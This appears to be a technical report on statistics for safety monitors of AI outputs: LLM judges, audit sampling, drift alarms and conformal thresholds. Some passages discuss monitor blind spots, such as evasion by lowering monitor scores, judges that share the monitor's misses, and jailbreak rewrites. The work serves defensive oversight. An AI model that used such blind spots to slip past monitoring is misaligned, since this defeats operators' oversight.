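*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. To save a monitor's operator more than half the labels, the judge therefore has to make fewer errors than there are harmful outputs. If 99.9% of outputs are harmless, a judge with 99.89% accuracy can't halve the number of labels, as the middle row of the table shows. In the paper's experiments on two standard benchmarks, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

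PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone, because the operator has to estimate the best weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with n human labels and normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 for 100 labels. Rare harm makes the weight harder to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about one harmful one, so the estimated weight would depend mostly on whether the judge caught it. The paper also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the weight from earlier weeks' audits.

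High agreement between a judge and human reviewers is weak evidence that the judge will work on live traffic. Sandoval and Topcu's judge agreed with human labels on 92% of one safety dataset. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for harmful compliance on a sample of 185 responses that included extra unsafe ones. In the worked example, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with reviewers 99.9% of the time. If a judge made errors on 8% of both classes, only about 1% of its flags would be correct and its kappa would be 0.02. Real traffic contains fewer borderline cases than safety datasets, so the judge's error rate would probably be much lower, but the operator would have to measure it.

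The number of human labels needed alongside an AI judge also differs greatly between judges. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports an analysis of online comments that needed 250 human labels alongside the model Haiku, which was also given the comment being answered, and more than 8,000 alongside the model Qwen.

An operator can combine a judge with stratified sampling, since the human audits don't have to be random. Treating the judge's flagged and unflagged outputs as two bands would reduce the 14,000 audits in the middle row to about 3,000. But about 2,730 of these would be of outputs the judge had cleared, and each harmful output found among them would count as 365 in the estimate. In three weeks out of four, reviewers would find none, and the estimate would be about 900 harmful outputs instead of 1,000.

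### Harm that both the judge and the monitor miss

A judge is most useful where the monitor fails, but language models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose the judge above catches all 800 harmful outputs that the monitor flags, but only half of the 200 that it misses. An operator who measured the judge's detection rate on the audit queue would get 100% and see no need for a correction. Even after people removed the judge's false positives, the operator would count 100 misses instead of 200 and estimate the monitor's detection rate at 89% instead of 80%.

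Human audits of outputs that both systems cleared would correct the error, but reviewers would have to read almost 100,000 of them to find ten of the remaining 100 harmful outputs. A judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap in what the two systems miss. The operator can also check for this overlap by giving the judge harmful outputs that the monitor is known to have missed.

The judge's error rates can also depend on which AI system it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one set of estimated error rates to several models without justification. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and comparing them between models. An operator should therefore collect new human labels when the company releases a new model, even if the judge stays the same.

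### When the judge changes

Providers sometimes update the model behind a judge without notice, which can look like a change in the traffic. Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. New traffic can't affect these scores, so a change in them must come from the judge. A betting-based test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. If this test raises an alarm before or soon after the main drift alarm, the operator attributes the change to the judge.

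Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers. When the judge changed from one version of Gemini to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system being judged. When stricter instructions lowered the judge's scores, the method identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. A conventional test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams without drift.

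Safety labels would be harder to protect this way. If a judge's false-positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would wrongly flag about two in 1,000 ordinary harmless anchors instead of one, too small a difference to notice. It would be better to use mostly borderline cases as anchors, since their labels are more likely to change. Even then, a fixed set of anchors can't show how the judge handles a new kind of attack.

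Li also found that when quality fell in only one topic, in a way the cheap judge couldn't recognise, a test on all topics together never detected the drop, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic did detect it. Having the stronger judge check more items as evidence of drift built up only matched a fixed rate for the faintest changes. Li notes that this fits a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that uncertainty-driven sampling has no long-run advantage over a fixed rate for one kind of PPI estimate. An operator will probably gain more from choosing bands well than from constantly adjusting the checking rate.

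### When reviewers disagree

Most of these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that reviewers agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. But false positives from human reviewers cause the same problem as those from an AI judge. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful, a random sample of 25,000 will contain about 25 false positives as well as 25 true ones, which doubles the estimated base rate.

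A second review of every output labeled harmful fixes most of this with little extra work, because there are only about 50 to check. It doesn't catch harm that the first reviewer missed. The operator can estimate how often reviewers miss harm by mixing known harmful examples into their work. Pinterest compares its judge with the majority vote of three reviewers. Using a majority vote reduces both kinds of error but triples the number of reviews. If each label comes from only one reviewer, the confidence interval should also allow for the chance that another reviewer would have disagreed, as *"You" Is Not Toxic* does.

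### Splitting a week's audits

The table shows how the 45 reviewers could divide their 10,790 weekly audits between catching harm and measuring what the monitor misses. The measurement audits come from the bottom of the queue. The operator divides them among bands as before, adding a band for outputs dropped from the queue.

| Measurement audits | Harmful outputs caught in the queue | Harmful outputs outside the queue | Standard error after one week | Standard error after 13 weeks |
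|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 1,000 | 789 | 211 | 252 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 776 | 224 | 181 | 50 |
| 4,450 | 736 | 264 | 126 | 35 |

Measurement audits sacrifice few catches because outputs just above the threshold have only about a 1% chance of being harmful. The earlier cost rule sets the threshold at 2%, so the bottom 4,450 outputs in the queue aren't worth auditing just to catch harm. About 2,000 measurement audits a week seems reasonable. That reduces catches by 3% and gives a usable estimate of misses each quarter.

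The same 2,000 audits can give an earlier warning of evasion. In a normal week, they would find about three harmful outputs. If attackers cut the detection rate from 80% to 20% by lowering their scores along the bell curve, the audits would find five or six. If the amount of harm had instead fallen by three-quarters, they would usually find one or none. The audits could therefore show within a week or two whether the monitor is failing or harm has fallen. This would take much longer if the evasive outputs all scored in the lowest band, where 600 extra misses would lead the audits to find only about 0.4 more harmful outputs a week.

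A judge could more than make up for the lost catches. If it screened the unflagged outputs and caught half of the 200 misses, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,090 outputs. Auditing these would catch 100 harmful outputs, while the last 1,090 audits in the monitor's queue catch about 12. Reviewers could then do 7,700 audits of the monitor's highest scores, 1,090 of the judge's flags and 2,000 for measurement. They would catch about 860 harmful outputs a week, 60 more than if they audited only the monitor's queue.

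## Can a threshold hold its error rate without calibrated probabilities?

An operator can keep a monitor's false-positive rate near a target without calibrated probabilities by setting the threshold so that the target fraction of harmless outputs scores above it. Keeping the detection rate near a target is much harder because it requires labels for harmful outputs the monitor missed. Several methods have proven guarantees, but these hold only on average, either over traffic that resembles the audit data or over a long run of outputs that are all labeled.

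### Auditing the highest scores

The simplest rule is to audit the highest-scoring outputs until the budget runs out, as fraud investigators do with their 100 cards a day. This fixes the workload, but the detection rate changes as the traffic changes. The table shows this rule at 10,790 audits a week under several changes to the worked example, assuming scores follow bell curves.

| Change | Harmful outputs caught | Detection rate | Harmful outputs missed | Precision |
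|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 80% | 200 | 7.4% |
| Traffic doubles | 1,430 | 72% | 570 | 13% |
| Base rate rises to 1% | 6,940 | 69% | 3,060 | 64% |
| Harmless scores rise (2% false positives at the old threshold) | 716 | 72% | 284 | 6.6% |
| Harmful scores fall (20% detection at the old threshold) | 206 | 21% | 794 | 1.9% |

The queue never gets longer, so its length can no longer be used to detect problems. The lowest audited score is a partial substitute. It rises by about 0.27 standard deviations when traffic doubles or harmless scores drift, but evasion lowers it by only 0.02, which would be easy to overlook.

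The rule also does not account for whether the budget is sensible. When the base rate rises to 1%, an output just below the cut-off has a 23% chance of being harmful, far above the 2% at which an audit is worthwhile.

### A threshold from ranks

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a ranking of scores to control an error rate. For false positives, it is the quantile threshold that Tehabsim and colleagues use, with a small correction for sample size. Given a target false positive rate α and n verified harmless outputs not used to train the monitor, the operator sets the threshold at the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1), rounded down.

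With 999 harmless outputs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If a new harmless output is equally likely to rank anywhere among the resulting 1,000 scores, its chance of scoring above the threshold is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if they are badly calibrated.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new output with any of the 999 would not change the probabilities, but benign drift breaks this assumption.

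Even without drift, the 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For a single sample of 999, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% has to set the threshold so that only four of the 999 score above it, instead of nine. In the worked example, that would typically lower the detection rate from 80% to about 72%.

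Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea to other kinds of error. The operator assigns each output a loss between 0 and B that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious, then chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the largest loss the next output could have. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 losses is equally likely to be the next output's, so its expected loss is at most their average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images of growths in the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each growth's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%.

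To control missed harm, the operator can set the threshold using only harmful outputs and count a loss of 1 for each miss. With 99 harmful outputs and a target of 20%, the threshold may miss 19 of them, since (19 + 1)/100 is 20%. The loss could also depend on how serious the harm is. This scheme doesn't work for precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses, the actual error can come close to the maximum possible.

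The target should apply to harmful outputs alone, because a monitor that flags nothing misses just 0.1% of all traffic in the worked example and so would meet a 1% limit on misses per output. Finding 99 harmful outputs takes about 99,000 random audits, and recalibrating the intercept takes about as many, so conformal methods don't save much auditing.

### A test on unfinished text

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies these thresholds to text as a model produces it. A second model, the verifier, scores the safety of each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. For calibration, a safe conversation counts as a false alarm if any of its steps would trigger an alarm. The guarantee therefore covers the whole conversation, so a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't grow to 40% over ten steps.

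They compared the conformal threshold and its high-confidence version with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method that trains a separate classifier for each step and raises an alarm when there is enough accumulated evidence that something is wrong. One set of tests used maths solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct). The other tests used single exchanges from the FineHarm dataset and longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model.

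False-alarm rates stayed within their targets, except that one version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. On the maths problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds but took longer to raise the alarm. The simple thresholds typically raised it about halfway through.

The verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. On FineHarm, where the verifier was trained on the same dataset, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. On the longer conversations, where the verifier was the general-purpose Llama Guard, they caught less than 80%. For Mistral's maths solutions, replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities cut the detection rate from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate near 30%.

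Schirmer and colleagues also set thresholds to limit missed errors on the maths problems. The limits held, but strict ones caused many false alarms, especially for Claude.

This is good evidence that a simple threshold is enough when the calibration data match the traffic, but the tests didn't include drift. The targets were also loose for a large service. At a 5% false-positive rate, the operator in the worked example would get about 50,000 false flags a week.

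### Weighting the audit data

If the traffic has changed in a known way, the operator can weight the audit data to resemble the new traffic. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each audited example by how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old data.

Suppose coding requests make up 10% of harmless audit data but 30% of harmless live traffic, and the monitor wrongly flags 4% of them and 0.67% of everything else. The false-positive rate is then 1% on the audit data but 1.7% on live traffic. To correct for this, the operator gives each harmless coding example in the audit data a weight of 3 and every other harmless example a weight of 0.78, then raises the threshold until the weighted share of these examples scoring above it is 1%.

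Weighting makes the sample less informative. A common measure of the loss, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses, is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With the weights above, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 690. Weighting also can't help with an attack that is absent from the audit data, because there are no examples of it to weight.

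Label shift is easier to handle. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) either weights examples by how much each class's share has changed or calibrates each class separately. A threshold set using only harmless outputs needs no correction, because label shift doesn't change the distribution of their scores.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights for changed inputs, and this can fail without visible signs. Leong tested weighting on the same four safety classifiers used to test the drift alarms. The method gave each prompt a prediction set, which could contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The target coverage, meaning the share of prompts whose set contains the true label, was 90%. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, and limited the weights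 to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the results when the new prompts were real jailbreaks.

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 300 |

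For the last three classifiers, the simple model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It classified none of the old prompts as similar to the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights are no better than no weights, and Leong attributes at least part of the remaining gains to a quirk of the formula. Equal weights also maximize the effective sample size, which an operator could easily mistake for a good sign.

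Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights brought coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong measured this improvement only on the real jailbreaks, not on paraphrased requests or automated attacks.

Part of the problem was probably too little data for so many dimensions. When Leong split unchanged prompts into two random groups, the weighting model for Text-Moderation distinguished the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other prompts. Testing the model on held-out data would reveal this overfitting. Training it requires no labels, so an operator with a million outputs a week could also use far more examples.

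The coverage figures are weaker evidence than the collapse. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs. Leong also didn't measure how many prompts received both labels. If those prompts went to reviewers, higher coverage could mean a much longer queue.

### Correcting the threshold after each label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every labelled outcome, without trying to describe the change in traffic. To apply their method to false positives, let aₜ be the share of harmless reference outputs that score above the threshold at time t. After each harmless output, the operator sets

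aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged the output and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. The table follows three outputs with a 1% target and a step size of 0.001.

| Harmless output | aₜ | Flagged? | Change | aₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | No | +0.001% | 1.001% |
| 2 | 1.001% | Yes | −0.099% | 0.902% |
| 3 | 0.902% | No | +0.001% | 0.903% |

One false flag moves the threshold as far as 99 correct decisions move it back, so the threshold stays steady only if the monitor flags 1% of harmless outputs. If harmless scores rose enough to double the false-positive rate, a would have to fall to about 0.47%. About 90% of that drop would happen within roughly 1,200 harmless outputs.

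Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 with a target error rate of 10%. That step would be too large for a 1% target, because a single false flag would cut the level *a* in half. In their tests on share prices, the method kept coverage close to 90% even for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

### What "any sequence" means

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T labelled outputs, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

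(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof makes no assumption about the data. If a falls below 0, the monitor flags nothing, so a rises again. If it goes above 1, the monitor flags everything and a falls. Because a can never go far outside that range, the long-run rate of false flags must approach its target. This holds even if attackers watch the monitor and use what they see to choose their next output.

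With the settings above, the bound is 991/T, so it takes about 991,000 labelled harmless outputs to guarantee that the average false positive rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The worked example has that many in a week. Reviewers label the flagged outputs, and the operator can treat the rest as harmless, which is wrong for about one in 5,000. A team that already reviews every flagged output can control false positives this way without extra audits.

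But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A monitor that flagged 1% of outputs at random would have an average false-positive rate of 1% but would catch only 1% of the harm. One that flagged everything on one day in a hundred and nothing on the others would have the same average false-positive rate, so the operator should also check the error rate over shorter periods. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports the error rate over the worst stretch of 100 or 250 predictions.

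### Late labels

Delayed labels can make the method overcorrect. Suppose the operator updates a once a day, using the day's false-positive rate for eₜ and a step size of 0.5. When the rate doubles to 2%, the first update lowers a from 1% to 0.5%, which is about right. But if reviewers take an extra day, the next batch of labels predates the correction and still shows 2%. The operator then lowers a to zero, and the monitor stops flagging anything. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of such overshoot. A smaller step size would reduce it but also slow the response to real changes.

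El Halabi and Brandt prove that the average error still approaches the target when labels are late, but their bound grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Their version in effect runs a separate copy of the update for each step of delay. If the operator updated after every output and labels took a day, it would run about 143,000 copies. With a step size of 0.001, the bound after a year would still allow any error rate from 0% to 100%.

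In the simulations, the effect of a delay depended on how long past errors remained informative. For one common type of drift, that duration predicted performance better than the delay itself, though it was less useful for other types. If the correlation between errors fades to 37% of its original value in three days, about 10% remains after a week. Week-old labels could therefore help with drift caused by a slowly growing customer base, but not with a jailbreak that people use for three days.

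### Labels that never arrive

Selective labels do more damage, particularly when the operator wants to control missed harm. If all the labelled harmful outputs come from the queue, the monitor has caught every one of them, so the adaptive rule would keep raising the threshold until the monitor flagged almost nothing. An ordinary conformal threshold would fail more slowly. Setting it to catch 80% of the harmful outputs in the queue would lower the true detection rate from 80% to 64%, and repeating this on the next queue would lower it to 51%.

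Random audits can fix this. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes a version of the rule that divides each update by the chance of seeing the label, the same weighting used in audits to estimate missed harm. If the operator audits one in 500 unflagged outputs, a miss found in the audit moves the threshold 500 times as far as it would with complete labels. The step size therefore has to be very small to keep the threshold stable, which makes the method slow to react.

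*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a milder problem, in which the true label appears only if the prediction set contains it. For example, the user of a search tool can confirm the right document only if it is among the results. In that setting a missing label means the prediction set was wrong, but a label that is missing because nobody audited an unflagged output gives no information about whether the monitor was right.

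*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to safety monitoring. For each output, its method either makes a prediction or requests the true label, and it gets no feedback on its predictions. It selects outputs to label at random and uses the labels to estimate how well each of a fixed set of thresholds would have done. Over T outputs, it requests labels for a share of about 1/∛T. For a million outputs, that is 1%, or 10,000 audits, slightly less than the weekly budget in the worked example.

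With 32 possible thresholds, those audits guarantee that expected coverage is at most 4.7 percentage points below a level the operator chooses. This guarantee is little use for rare harm, because it doesn't apply to harmful outputs separately, and labelling everything harmless would already give 99.9% coverage. It also assumes that attackers choose all their outputs in advance, so it doesn't hold for attackers who learn from bans and refusals.

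Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safe prompts and 13 categories of risky ones. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. Their method used labels for about 5% of prompts, but at similar coverage its prediction sets were only slightly larger than those of adaptive conformal inference with every label. This is encouraging for common kinds of harm. However, the sets for rewritten prompts still contained about three of the 14 possible labels on average in one test, so many of them would not have shown whether a prompt was safe.

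### Recalibrating after each label

The same approach can update probabilities instead of a threshold. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) adjusts the intercept and slope of the calibration regression after each label. The method's total log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, is provably never much higher than that of the best fixed intercept and slope chosen with hindsight. This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes.

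This guarantee is relative to the best fixed intercept and slope, so if no fixed pair would work well, the online version may not either. The theorem also requires scores between 0.01 and 0.99, but most harmless outputs should score far below 0.01. Its bound for the algorithm used in the paper grows exponentially with the size of the correction. An operator should therefore correct for a large known difference in base rate before starting the online updates.

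Gupta and Ramdas add a form of histogram binning that updates each bin's frequency as labels arrive. In tests on four public datasets with artificial drift, this method had the lowest calibration error. Refitting the intercept and slope at regular intervals did almost as well as updating them after every label, so an operator may not need the constant updates.

Another variant chooses at random between nearby probabilities so that an adversary can't exploit a predictable forecast. It guarantees calibration for any sequence, but with a million labels, the bound on the average error is about 6 percentage points even at the best bin width, which is far too loose for a base rate of 0.1%. All the versions also assume a label for every prediction, so labels from the queue alone would not be enough.

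### Choosing between an error rate and a probability

| Method | What it holds steady | Labels needed | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores up to the budget | Number of audits | None | Both error rates |
| Conformal threshold from harmless outputs | False-positive rate, if harmless traffic stays the same | Harmless outputs | Detection rate and precision |
| Conformal threshold from harmful outputs | Detection rate, if attacks stay the same | Harmful outputs, including misses | Length of the queue |
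| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run average error rate | Nearly every decision | Error rate in a given week |
| Recalibration | Match between scores and observed harm | Both kinds, across the range of scores | Harm at scores that nobody audits |

How to set the threshold depends on what the operator wants to limit. A false-positive target is easy to maintain and limits how many false flags reviewers have to handle. But the operator can't use it to tell whether the audits are worthwhile, because the cost rule requires probabilities.

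These methods don't help much with ranking a single monitor's outputs for audit, since they normally leave the order of the scores unchanged. Calibrated probabilities become useful when several monitors share a team of reviewers. Suppose an output from one monitor has a 2% chance of being harmful, with $500 of harm at stake, and an output from another has a 0.5% chance, with $10,000 at stake. Auditing the first averts $10 of harm on average, compared with $50 for the second. Reviewers could not work out this difference from the monitors' raw scores or false-positive rates.

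A stable false-positive rate is nearly enough to forecast the workload, because false flags make up 93% of the queue in the worked example. If the base rate doubled, the queue would grow by only 7%, from 10,790 to 11,580, but the number of harmful outputs in it would double from 800 to 1,600. An operator who needed to plan for bans or investigations would want calibrated scores to predict that increase.
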